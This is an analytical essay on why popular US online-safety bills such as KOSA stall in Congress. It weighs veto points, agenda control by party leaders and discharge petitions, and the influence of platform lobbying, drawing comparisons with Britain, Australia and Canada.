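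The second and third rows show what happens just outside that range. Legislator 3 rejects a move from 2.2 to 4 because 2.2 is closer to her position, but she accepts a move to 3.7. The sponsors can pass a bill if they weaken it until she prefers it to existing law.

A president's veto threat widens the range of existing policies that Congress cannot change, because a bill's supporters then need two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, the deciding vote becomes the 67th senator's instead of the 60th's.

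The model fits well with the fact that major laws usually pass with large majorities from both parties, as they must if 60 senators have to agree. It also fits well with the way long periods without change can end suddenly, when an election replaces a pivotal member or events make existing law look much worse. A law can also become outdated while its text stays the same. The 1998 children's privacy law, which covers only children under 13, looked adequate to more legislators before most teenagers had smartphones.

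The model also explains some well-known failures. The 2013 background-check amendment had a Senate majority but fell short of 60 votes, which put it in the same position as the proposal with four supporters out of seven.

### Opposition to changes that people would later support

Krehbiel assumes that legislators know what each policy would do. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that uncertainty can protect existing policy even under simple majority rule and even when most people would gain from a change.

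"Resistance to Reform" (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example with 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If all the voters knew how it would affect them, it would pass 51 to 49. Suppose instead that 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of these 51 expects to lose about 76 cents (49 losses of $1, less two gains of $5, divided by 51). They all vote no, and the reform fails 51 to 49.

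If a government adopted the reform anyway, the two hidden winners would learn that they had gained, and 51 voters would then want to keep it. This favours existing policy, because voters can repeal a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but if they reject one that most of them would have liked, they never find out. Fernandez and Rodrik pointed to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of many businesses, which later defended them.

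The argument applies only partly to online safety. The voters in the example oppose the reform beforehand, whereas most people polled about online-safety bills say they support them. The argument applies better to organised groups and the legislators who listen to them. The LGBTQ groups that opposed early versions of KOSA could not know which officials would enforce it or which online communities platforms might remove. Small platforms could not know what a court would call reasonable care. Some of these groups and platforms might have found after a few years that the law did them no harm, but they had to decide whether to oppose it before they could find out.

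An open-ended standard such as a duty of care probably gives those who could lose from a bill more to worry about than a short list of specific requirements would, though the list might protect fewer children.

### Britain and Australia

If veto points stop online-safety bills in the United States, similar bills should pass more easily in countries with fewer veto points. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy is generally harder to change when more actors have to agree and when their preferences differ more. Britain and Australia have both passed major online-safety laws, though one took much longer than the other.

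British ministers proposed a statutory duty of care for online platforms in a white paper, a formal policy statement, in April 2019. They introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, one month after Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced KOSA. The bill became law on 26 October 2023, after 19 months in Parliament and four and a half years after the white paper. The act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks to users from illegal content and the risks to children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

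The Conservative government won an 80-seat majority in the House of Commons in 2019 and controlled most of the timetable there. The House of Lords can amend and delay a government bill but can seldom stop it. Even so, two prime ministers left office before the Online Safety Bill passed. Ministers paused it in July 2022 while the Conservative Party chose a new leader. The government then removed the bill's duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, which critics in the party had said would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. KOSA's sponsors narrowed their bill for similar reasons. In Britain, however, the critics could not keep the rest of the bill from a vote.

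Australia's parliament took eight days to pass a bill barring people under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The government introduced it on 21 November 2024, and both houses had agreed on the text by 29 November, after one day of Senate committee hearings. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, and platforms that do not take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

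Fewer veto points cannot be the whole explanation, because Australia's Senate can also block bills. The governing Labor Party held only about a third of the Senate's seats, so it needed other parties' votes to pass its popular age limit for platforms. It got them from the conservative opposition, whose leader had promised an age limit before the government did. In the same week, the government abandoned a bill on online misinformation, which faced more serious opposition on free-speech grounds, because it could not find a Senate majority.

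Canada also shows that a parliamentary system does not guarantee that such bills pass. Its government introduced an Online Harms Act in February 2024 but had no majority in the House of Commons, and members of other parties objected to the bill's hate-speech provisions. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

Several other things differed between these countries and the United States. The British and Australian governments wrote their bills with the prime minister's backing, while KOSA and the House's version came from individual members of Congress. Party discipline is also stronger in both countries. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and Australia's constitution protects only political communication, and only by implication, so neither government's bill had to satisfy speech protections as broad as the First Amendment. The largest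 platforms are American companies, so British and Australian voters had less reason to worry about jobs and investment. Any of these factors could explain some of the difference in outcomes, and three countries are too few to separate their effects.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that where one party controls the legislative timetable, a leader who wants an online-safety law can get one in some form. Disagreements over its content tend to change the bill rather than stop it. Members of Congress can disagree just as much, but no one there has the power to force a settlement.

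### What the view cannot explain

These rules apply to almost every bill, so they cannot explain why some popular bills pass and others do not. In March 2024 House members introduced a bill to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. It became law 50 days later as part of a foreign aid package. KOSA expired in a Congress with the same committees and filibuster.

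The count of popular proposals has the same limit. A 43 percent chance of success makes one failure unremarkable, but the general rate makes repeated failures harder to explain. If five unrelated proposals each had a 43 percent chance, all five would fail only about 6 percent of the time. Online-safety bills share sponsors, opponents and legal problems, so this calculation exaggerates how unlikely a run of failures would be. But that correlation is also a reason to look for something the bills have in common besides the rules.

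KOSA fits Krehbiel's model especially poorly. The Senate's lopsided vote in 2024 shows that the pivotal senator preferred the bill to existing law. The bill then expired without a House vote, which a model of how legislators vote cannot explain.

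## The view that leaders and committee chairs keep popular bills from a vote

Many advocates of online-safety bills believe the House would have passed KOSA in 2024 if its leaders had scheduled a vote. On this view, most members of a chamber support a popular bill, but the few people who control the schedule stop it without having to win a vote.

Testing this view requires knowing how members would have voted on bills that never came to a vote. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from other kinds of legislation.

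### How a majority party controls the agenda

Political scientists also call gatekeeping negative agenda control. In the best-known account of it, *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Cox and McCubbins compare the majority party in the House to a cartel. They argue that the majority has had negative agenda control since 1890, when the House adopted rules that stopped the minority from stalling its business. Voters judge candidates partly by their party, so a bill that divides or embarrasses the party can hurt all its members. The members therefore give the Speaker, the committee chairs and the Rules Committee control of the schedule, and expect them to prevent floor votes on bills that most of the party dislikes.

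In the hypothetical seven-member chamber, legislators stand at positions 1 to 7 by how strictly they want to regulate platforms. Suppose legislators 1 to 4 form the majority party, existing policy is at 2.5, and a bill would move it to 4. The bill would pass 4 to 3 under simple majority rule, because legislator 4 would join the three members of the minority party. But legislators 1, 2 and 3 prefer existing policy, and they are most of the majority party. A leader who answers to them will not schedule the bill, and policy will stay at 2.5.

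If the bill did come up and pass, it would "roll" the majority party. A party's roll rate is the share of final votes on which most of its members vote no but the bill passes. If leaders screen bills as Cox and McCubbins describe, the majority's roll rate should be close to zero. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2023) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of final votes on bills in Congress rolled the majority party between 2013 and 2021.

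Critics accept the number but doubt that leaders cause it. Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, built a model in which members vote only on their own preferences, with some randomness, and party has no effect on what they do. He found that roll rates overstate the influence of parties, especially the majority, and that House data were consistent with the model. Patterson and Schwartz (2020), in *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, calculated how often rolls would happen by chance and got rates close to the real ones.

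The seven-member chamber can produce the same result without a leader. If a bill needs five votes, legislators 3 and 5 are the pivots. Legislator 4 will support any stricter rule that legislator 3 accepts, so half of the majority party is in favour and the bill cannot roll the party by passing against the votes of most of its members. Legislators 1 to 4 will support any looser rule that legislator 5 accepts. The majority's roll rate is therefore zero, even though nobody has kept a bill off the floor. The House needs only a simple majority, but it would show much the same pattern if it ignored bills with no chance in the Senate.

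The Senate is also a problem for the cartel account. Its leaders have no equivalent of the House Rules Committee and much weaker control of amendments, yet Shor and Kistner cite research showing that Senate majorities are rolled about as rarely as House majorities. The theory's account of members' motives also failed a test in *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House*, which found that agenda control had no direct effect on how majority-party members did in elections.

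Patterson and Schwartz add that a roll does not prove that leaders have lost control, because leaders sometimes want one. In April 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on aid to Ukraine. The House passed the aid 311 to 112, although more Republicans voted against it than for it. The vote counts as a loss for the majority party in the roll rate, even though the party's own leader chose to hold it.

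### What happened when states changed the rules

A better test would change the rules while the legislators and their preferences stay the same. Colorado came close in 1988. Until then, a committee chair in its legislature could kill a bill by never taking it up. Almost 72 percent of voters approved a state constitutional amendment known as GAVEL, short for "Give a Vote to Every Legislator". It required committees to hold a hearing and a vote on every bill, abolished the House Rules Committee and barred parties from binding their members to vote together, according to SNAC's *GAVEL (Amendment)*, an entry in a database of archival records. The ballot title, which Ballotpedia's *Colorado Measure Referral, Initiative 8 (1988)* reproduces, also required each chamber to put bills on its calendar in the order committees reported them.

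*Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, 2010) compares votes in the Colorado House with and without these powers. According to the summary in *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research* (Hamm, 2019), once leaders lost them, bills passed more often over the opposition of most majority-party members, and legislation shifted to the left. The cartel theory predicts this, since Republicans held the majority. However, the ban on binding votes took effect at the same time, so weaker party discipline may explain some of the change.

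Their other test used the California Assembly, where bills that would cost the state a lot of money go to a "suspense file" and majority-party leaders decide which ones get out. Other bills skip this step. Screened bills that passed were significantly more likely than other bills to pass against the opposition of most minority-party members. The same members voted on both groups, but expensive bills differ from cheap ones in ways that could also divide the parties.

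In both states the majority used its control to hold back bills that would split its own members and to spend more floor time on bills that divide the two parties. The effects were not large. According to an anonymous summary of the paper, Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, the majority did well and the minority badly whether or not leaders had the extra powers. The summary's author infers that persuasion and party cohesion matter even more than formal control of the schedule. The majority may also have done better because members of the same party agree with one another.

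In 2013, Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman used a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures and their own survey of legislative clerks to find out who could block bills in each of the 99 state chambers, then compared roll rates for 1999 and 2000. Majorities were rolled significantly less often where their leaders could block bills in committee and again on the way to the floor. This study covers many more legislatures than the Colorado one, but chambers with different rules also differ in other ways, such as how much members of the majority agree with one another.

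Shor and Kistner's later data suggest that which party holds the majority can change the roll rate by more than most differences in rules are likely to. Across all 50 states from 2011 to 2023, the majority roll rate averaged 1.2 percent, with 1.6 percent under Republican majorities and 0.4 percent under Democratic ones. The gap persisted within states where both parties had held power. In the New Hampshire House, the rate fell from 4.5 percent to 0.9 percent when Democrats took over in 2013, then rose to 20 percent after Republicans won the chamber back.

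The amount of policy that changes is a more useful measure than the roll rate for bills that stall, and Crosson (2019) measured it directly in *Stalemate in the States*. Using bill counts and states' compliance with the Affordable Care Act between 1995 and 2014, the paper found less policy change where majority-party leaders could control the voting calendar, even among states whose legislators were similarly polarised. Leaders' control acts as an extra veto point. The states did not choose their rules at random, but the finding agrees with the Colorado result, and together they are good evidence that gatekeeping powers slow legislation to some degree.

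### How much still passes with both parties

The majority party usually passes laws with support from much of the minority, even though its leaders and committee chairs control which bills get a vote. *Non-Party Government* (Curry and Lee 2019) examines House and Senate votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress, on average, more than 71 percent of the minority party's House members voted for these bills, and in most Congresses more than 80 percent did. Landmark laws had less minority support, averaging 66 percent.

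They also listed 254 priorities that majority parties had announced between 1985 and 2016 and checked the outcomes. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20 percent and nothing on 49 percent. Its failure rate rose over the period, although leaders were gaining power over committees and the floor. Leaders can stop a bill on their own, but to pass one they usually need the other party, the other chamber and the president.

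Curry and Lee found that most laws have support from both parties, but this doesn't show that most bills with such support become law. Their data on votes include only bills that became law, so they leave out bills like KOSA, which had support from both parties but no House vote. Sponsors of online-safety bills sometimes treat such support as a sign that a bill is close to passing.

### Three technology bills without a floor vote

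In 2022 and 2024 three prominent technology bills won lopsided or bipartisan votes and then waited for a leader to schedule the next one.

| Bill | Strongest vote | Who controlled the next step | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | Speaker Nancy Pelosi | Weaker protections than California law |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), 2022 | Senate committee, 16–6 | Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Fewer than 60 votes |
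| KOSA, 2024 | Full Senate, 91–3 | Speaker Mike Johnson | Risk to free speech |

The ADPPA would have set national rules on how companies collect and use personal data and overridden most state privacy laws. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote it with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican. The committee approved it in July 2022, with only two members, both California Democrats, voting no. On 1 September Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their state's law, and she did not schedule a vote.

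A House majority would probably have passed the bill, since nearly every member of a large committee had voted for it. But Californians held about a fifth of the Democrats' House seats, and California's governor and attorney general opposed overriding the state's law. A floor vote would have divided the majority party, and leaders in the Colorado study avoided such votes. Besides Pelosi, another obstacle was Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. She thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak and never held a markup on it.

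Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, in 2024. This time House Republican leaders objected, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled her committee's June markup of the bill. KOSA was on the same agenda, so the dispute about privacy law also delayed the online-safety bill.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), an antitrust bill, would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The House Judiciary Committee narrowly approved one version in June 2021, and five Republicans joined every Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee to approve another in January 2022. Amy Klobuchar, its lead Democratic sponsor, said it had the 60 votes it needed, but Schumer disagreed. Four Democratic senators had asked Klobuchar to change the bill so that it could not hamper platforms' efforts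 to remove harmful content, which suggests that some of the votes she was counting on were uncertain.

Schumer never called a cloture vote, which would have settled whether AICOA had the 60 votes it needed. If he was right that it didn't, the 60-vote rule stopped the bill, and a vote would have changed only the public record. If Klobuchar was right that it did, Schumer blocked a bill that would have passed the Senate. Because this was never tested, AICOA is much weaker evidence of gatekeeping than ADPPA.

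In August 2024, soon after the Senate vote on KOSA, a House Republican leadership aide said that members across the party had raised concerns and that the House could not take up the Senate text as it stood. The House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill's duty of care in September and approved it by voice vote, although several members of both parties wanted further changes.

In December Blackburn and Blumenthal published another version, which they had negotiated with the social media company X to address fears of censorship. Elon Musk, who owned X and was close to the incoming president, endorsed it. Johnson said that he supported the bill's aims but that Congress had to get the details right when regulating speech, and that he hoped to return to it the next year. The year-end spending bill that congressional leaders published later that month included a measure on sexually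 explicit deepfakes but not KOSA. The spending bill collapsed within days, so KOSA might have failed even if it had been included.

KOSA is a clear case of gatekeeping because Johnson had the power to hold a vote and chose not to. It is less certain that the House would have passed the Senate's text. Only three senators opposed it, but House Republicans have since written several versions that weaken or remove the duty of care, so some of them evidently shared Johnson's objection.

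### Getting round a gatekeeper

House members who want a vote that their leaders refuse can file a discharge petition once the bill has spent at least 30 legislative days in committee. A legislative day is usually a day on which the House meets. Sponsors now often petition to discharge a special rule that sets the terms of debate for the bill, so they can block hostile amendments. Once 218 members have signed, the petition must wait seven more legislative days. A signer can then announce a plan to call it up, and the Speaker has to schedule it within two legislative days. Starting late in a Congress is risky because the House may not meet on enough days to complete these steps.

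For two decades, discharge petitions rarely reached 218 signatures, but they have done so much more often since 2024. The table lists some of the petitions that reached 218 and the votes that followed.

| Subject | 218th signature | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security benefits for some public workers | September 2024 | House passed it 327–75; became law |
| Remote voting for members who are new parents | March 2025 | Leaders tried to block it; sponsor accepted a smaller change |
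| Release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | November 2025 | House passed it 427–1; became law within days |
| Union rights of federal workers | November 2025 | House passed it 231–195 |
| Three-year extension of health insurance subsidies | December 2025 | House passed it 230–196 |

Discharge petitions continued at this pace in 2026. In June, Democrats were preparing to force three floor votes in a single week (Green, *Democrats exercise a House floor power grab amid small margins*, 2026). In September, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, was the 218th member to sign the petition for a long-stalled veterans' bill (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026). Newsroom America reported that the House planned to vote on 12 November on the Major Richard Star Act, a bill on veterans' disability pay, under a petition led by Democrats. By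 11 November, a petition on a second Epstein bill had also reached 218 signatures (ABC News, *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures*, 2026).

The increase is mainly due to the narrow House majority Republicans won in 2024. When all 214 Democrats signed, as they did on the first Epstein petition and the one on insurance subsidies, four Republicans were enough. A party with a 30-seat majority would be much harder to split. Jackman found in 2014 that majority parties in state legislatures have weaker control of the agenda where a floor majority can extract bills from committee.

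Leaders can still obstruct petitions. In April 2025 Johnson tried to block the one on remote voting by adding a provision against it to an unrelated procedural measure. Nine Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat that measure, which halted the House's other business for the week. That autumn he waited seven weeks to swear in Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had promised to sign the Epstein petition and became its 218th signer on the day she took office.

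A successful petition also affects only the House. The Senate has no equivalent procedure, as Seriously Politics' *What a Discharge Petition Does* (2026) explains. Before the House passed the three-year extension of insurance subsidies, the Senate had already rejected it in a 51 to 48 vote, nine short of cloture. Petitions therefore could not help KOSA in late 2026, when its sponsors were waiting for Thune to bring S. 1748 to the Senate floor. The sponsors could try to offer it as an amendment to another bill, but the majority leader can usually prevent votes on amendments.

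KOSA's House supporters could have tried a discharge petition in 2024, but no petition for the bill reached 218 signatures. The Social Security petition succeeded that September under the same Speaker. That bill had more than 300 cosponsors, and retired teachers and police officers had campaigned for it for years. Its supporters also agreed on the text, while KOSA's House supporters were still arguing over which version they wanted.

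### Whether leaders block bills or shield their members

Some people who study Congress think leaders and committee chairs get too much of the blame for stalled bills. A member can cosponsor a popular bill, tell voters about it and quietly ask the Speaker not to schedule it. The Speaker takes the criticism, and the member never has to vote no. If this is common, the bills stall because members oppose them, and a new Speaker would get the same requests.

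The online-safety record gives this argument some support, because the people who held up the bills came from both parties and did not all dislike them. Schumer held up KOSA first, although he backed it, followed by Johnson and later Ted Cruz. Pelosi and Cantwell, both Democrats, resisted the privacy bills, and Republican leaders did so later. It is unlikely that all of them acted out of personal preference alone, so new committee chairs in 2027 may make less difference than advocates hope.

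Cosponsorship is also a poor guide to how much members will risk for a bill. In the previous Congress, more than 300 House members cosponsored the Major Richard Star Act, well over the two-thirds needed to pass it under suspension of the rules, but it did not get a floor vote.

The petitions, by contrast, suggest that some members will vote for a blocked bill even if they won't sign a petition to bring it to the floor. Only four Republicans signed the first Epstein petition, but all except one of the Republicans who voted on the bill supported it. President Trump had dropped his opposition two days earlier, which made a yes vote much easier, so the margin is weak evidence of how members would have voted in September. Still, Trump changed his position only when a vote had become unavoidable. Seventeen Republicans voted for the insurance subsidies, including 13 who had not signed the petition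 for that bill. However, bills that attract 218 signatures have unusually strong support, and an average blocked bill would probably do worse on the floor.

Members who want to avoid a public vote on a bill can do so only because leaders have the power to withhold one. Some of these members would vote for the bill if they had to vote in public. In those cases, the rules that let leaders withhold a vote help cause the bill's failure, even though the leader is doing what members asked. Replacing the Speaker would change little, but a rule like Colorado's, which gives every bill a vote, might change the outcome. It would not help a bill that most members are willing to oppose openly.

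ADPPA fits the gatekeeping view best, because the 53–2 committee vote shows wide support among members who knew the bill well. KOSA is harder to place because the full House has never voted on its duty of care, so neither side can show how many members would back it. When House leaders finally allowed a vote on their own version in June 2026, they used suspension of the rules, which bars amendments, so no member could propose restoring that provision.

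## The view that industry lobbying stops them

Many supporters of online-safety bills think technology companies persuaded leaders and committee chairs to hold the bills back. The companies have a clear motive. Platforms such as Instagram and YouTube earn more from advertising when users stay longer, and KOSA's duty of care would apply to the features that keep minors there. It is harder to show that the companies' lobbying is why the bills stalled.

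### How much the platforms spend

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent, who lobbied for them and on which subjects. The table gives totals, in millions of dollars, for the owners of five large social platforms. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alphabet owns YouTube.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | about 13 |
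| Alphabet | about 15 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 10.4 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Snap | about 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Meta's 2024 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). The others come from three analyses by the nonprofit Issue One: *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns for tighter regulation of the platforms, but it takes its numbers from the companies' own filings. ByteDance's 2026 figure includes TikTok's new American joint venture.

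Meta paid 89 lobbyists in 2025, about one for every six members of Congress. Alphabet paid 111 in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its revenue for the same three months was $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026), or about $5.9 million every 12 minutes.

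These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, because the law doesn't require them to divide spending by bill. In a 2025 filing republished by Quiver Quantitative, Meta listed KOSA and COPPA 2.0 along with bills on payment scams, AI whistleblowers and app stores. Listing a bill also doesn't mean a company opposes it. Meta listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on sexually explicit deepfakes, which it publicly supported.

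Issue One counted $71 million of lobbying by eight technology companies in 2025, including spending by Microsoft, Snap and X, which had endorsed KOSA in early 2024. But lobbying totals leave out advertising and campaigns that urge citizens to contact Congress, which companies don't have to report as lobbying.

Meta's lobbying spending also did not rise when the bills advanced. It spent about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025, even though the House and a Senate committee both voted on online-safety bills in 2026.

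### What Meta did about KOSA, and what its critics infer

The best-documented attempt to change KOSA became public in June 2026. *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Meta had asked for legal immunity from claims that products such as Instagram harm children. *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children* (Mion, 2026) reported that Meta wanted the immunity written into KOSA and faced thousands of such complaints at the time. Issue One says the clause would have protected the whole industry.

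Issue One calls the clause a "poison pill", a provision that makes a bill unacceptable to its own supporters. But Meta may simply have wanted the immunity. It would have gained whether KOSA became law with the clause or lost its supporters because of it.

Meta does not seem to have got what it asked for. The bill that the House passed ten days after the news reports preserves state tort and product liability law. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) described the Senate committee's August vote as setting up a fight with the House over whether to hold Meta and Google liable for harm to minors.

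Other evidence against the companies depends on timing or access. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, leaving a meeting in Majority Leader Thune's office. In December 2024, the month Speaker Johnson said he would not rush KOSA, Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana, Johnson's home state. The table separates these events from the conclusions critics have drawn, or might draw, from them.

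| What happened | Possible inference | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Meta spent record sums on lobbying in 2024 and 2025 and listed KOSA among its subjects | The spending stopped KOSA | The totals cover dozens of other subjects |
| Zuckerberg met in Thune's office on 26 March 2026 | The meeting explains why S. 1748 has had no floor vote | The bill was still in committee then, and remained there until August |
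| Meta announced the Louisiana data centre in December 2024 | Johnson withheld a vote in return | House Republican leaders had already objected to the Senate text in August, and companies plan such sites long in advance |

Issue One goes further and writes that the industry's 2025 spending "paid off", because Congress did little while the White House adopted policies the companies wanted. But Congress does little about most proposals, including those nobody spends money to defeat. Testing whether the spending caused these outcomes requires comparing many issues, including ones where the side with less money won.

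### How often the richer side wins

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To sample everything lobbyists work on, including issues that never reach the news, they drew organisations at random from lobbying filings, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers.

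They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and sorted the people and groups involved into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. They then followed all 98 issues for four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had not changed on about six issues in ten after four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot.

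Baumgartner and colleagues could compare the opposing sides' lobbying budgets on 64 issues. The side that spent more got the outcome it wanted on 52 percent of them. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent of the time, and the side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 55 percent. None of these rates differed significantly from 50 percent. They reported that resources altogether explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

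These comparisons mix sides that wanted change with sides that wanted to prevent it. Baumgartner and colleagues also modelled the two groups separately. They compared each side's resources with its opponents' using an index of ten resources, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and membership. The table gives the predicted chance that a side had got its way after two years.

| Side | Weak in resources (20th percentile) | Strong in resources (80th percentile) | Administration not on the other side | Administration on the other side |
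|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

Money helped both defenders and challengers. Strong defenders lost 6 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for weak ones. Strong challengers were nearly twice as likely to succeed as weak ones but still failed about two times in three. After four years, the defenders' advantage from resources was smaller, and the challengers' had disappeared. These estimates are rough because the models use only 63 defending sides and 107 challenging ones.

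The platforms that oppose KOSA are defending existing policy. In the model, a defender with few resources still won 76 percent of the time, so most of the platforms' advantage would come from defending existing policy and a smaller part from their money.

The administration's position made more difference than resources did. The administration pushed for change on 12 of the 98 issues, and significant change followed on seven of them within two years. If the White House supports the duty of care, as one supporter of KOSA said in June, its support could matter more to the bill than Meta's budget.

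### Why money can matter without showing up in the results

Baumgartner and colleagues gave several reasons why resources could influence outcomes even if the statistical link between the two is weak, and they did not conclude that money is unimportant.

Rich groups often have poor allies. Across the 98 issues, the correlation between an organisation's lobbying spending and that of its allies was only 0.17. In one case, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign against a 3 percent federal tax on phone service and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups as its public face. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so when rich and poor groups are allies, a group's wealth cannot predict its success very well.

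KOSA's opponents are just as mixed. They have included NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, and the American Civil Liberties Union. A member of Congress who opposes the bill can cite the civil liberties argument in public without appearing to defend Meta. The two groups can help each other this way without coordinating.

Spending by one side also tends to draw spending by the other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The richer side kept existing policy on six of the seven issues where it was defending it, and won change on five of the 12 where it wanted change. Online safety may be more like those seven issues than a typical one. In the study, the average business spent about $1 million on lobbying and the average citizens' group $178,000, and the gap between Meta and a parents' group is much wider.

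Existing policy also reflects earlier victories. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, where banks had long collected fees on loans that the government guaranteed and needed only to prevent change. Platforms have a similar advantage in Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Meta lists Section 230 among its regular lobbying subjects. In a study like this one, each year in which Congress leaves the law alone would count as "no change", although the protection is worth a great deal to the companies.

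The sample included only issues that a lobbyist was already working on. If a member drops an idea because she expects the industry to fight it, nobody lobbies on it and no study of lobbying can include it. This kind of influence could be large, but it doesn't explain KOSA well, because members have introduced, amended and voted on that bill for almost five years.

Money can also affect how hard a supporter works for a cause. One lobbyist told the researchers that a close ally in Congress voted as the lobbyist wanted on a bill but "did not twist arms". The lobbyist thought the ally was trying to raise money from business, especially the technology industry, and so did not want to lead the fight. The vote alone would have looked like a success for the lobbyist. A party leader who held back on KOSA for the same reason could praise and cosponsor the bill but never give it floor time, and his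 votes and statements would not reveal why.

### What a small change in the odds is worth

Companies can have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying even if it barely changes a bill's chances. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) traced 538 proposed energy policies through the 445 bills that contained them in 2007 and 2008. Congress enacted 45 of the policies but only five of the bills, because it often moved a policy from one bill to another. For example, a solar tax credit failed in an energy bill but became law as part of the 2008 bank rescue.

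Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. They did not report how much they spent on each policy, so Kang built a model in which four groups of companies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) choose how much to spend for or against each policy. Kang then fit the model to the record of who lobbied and what Congress enacted.

In the model, lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only about 0.05 percentage points, yet it earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so even that small a change could be worth more than the lobbying cost.

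Opponents got much more for their money than supporters. By Kang's estimate, a group lobbying alone could lower a policy's chance by at most 1.2 points with $3 million, while a lone supporter could raise it by at most 0.05 points with the same amount. If a bill's chance without lobbying is p and a single opponent spends s dollars, the new chance is:

p / (1 + 0.000163 × s^0.2885)

In Gilens and Page's count, proposals with 80 percent support became policy 43 percent of the time. If a popular bill started with that chance of becoming policy, an opponent who spent $3 million would lower it to 42.5 percent. The first $66,000 would account for about a third of that drop, because each additional dollar has less effect.

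The value of this half-point depends on what the law would cost the company. The top figure in the table is the $18 billion Meta agreed to pay to settle claims by nearly all the states (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026).

| Cost of the law to the company | Value of a one-point cut in its chance | Value of the half-point cut that $3 million buys |
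|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.6 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5.1 million |
| $18 billion | $180 million | $92 million |

If a bill would cost the company $500 million, the company would lose money by spending the full $3 million on lobbying and do better to spend less. If the bill would cost $18 billion, the company would get back about 30 times what it spent. Meta's entire 2025 lobbying budget would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an $18 billion cost by 0.15 percentage points.

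The settlement is only a guide to how much liability can cost. It covers past conduct, while KOSA would mainly require companies to change how they design their products. KOSA would also cost Meta less if the settlement already obliges it to make some of the same changes. KOSA's backers say a law is still needed (Roll Call, *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say*, 2026).

The calculation weakens the common argument that Meta's large lobbying budget shows that lobbying decides outcomes. The budget is good evidence that the company has a lot at stake, but spending that much would be rational even if lobbying usually made no difference.

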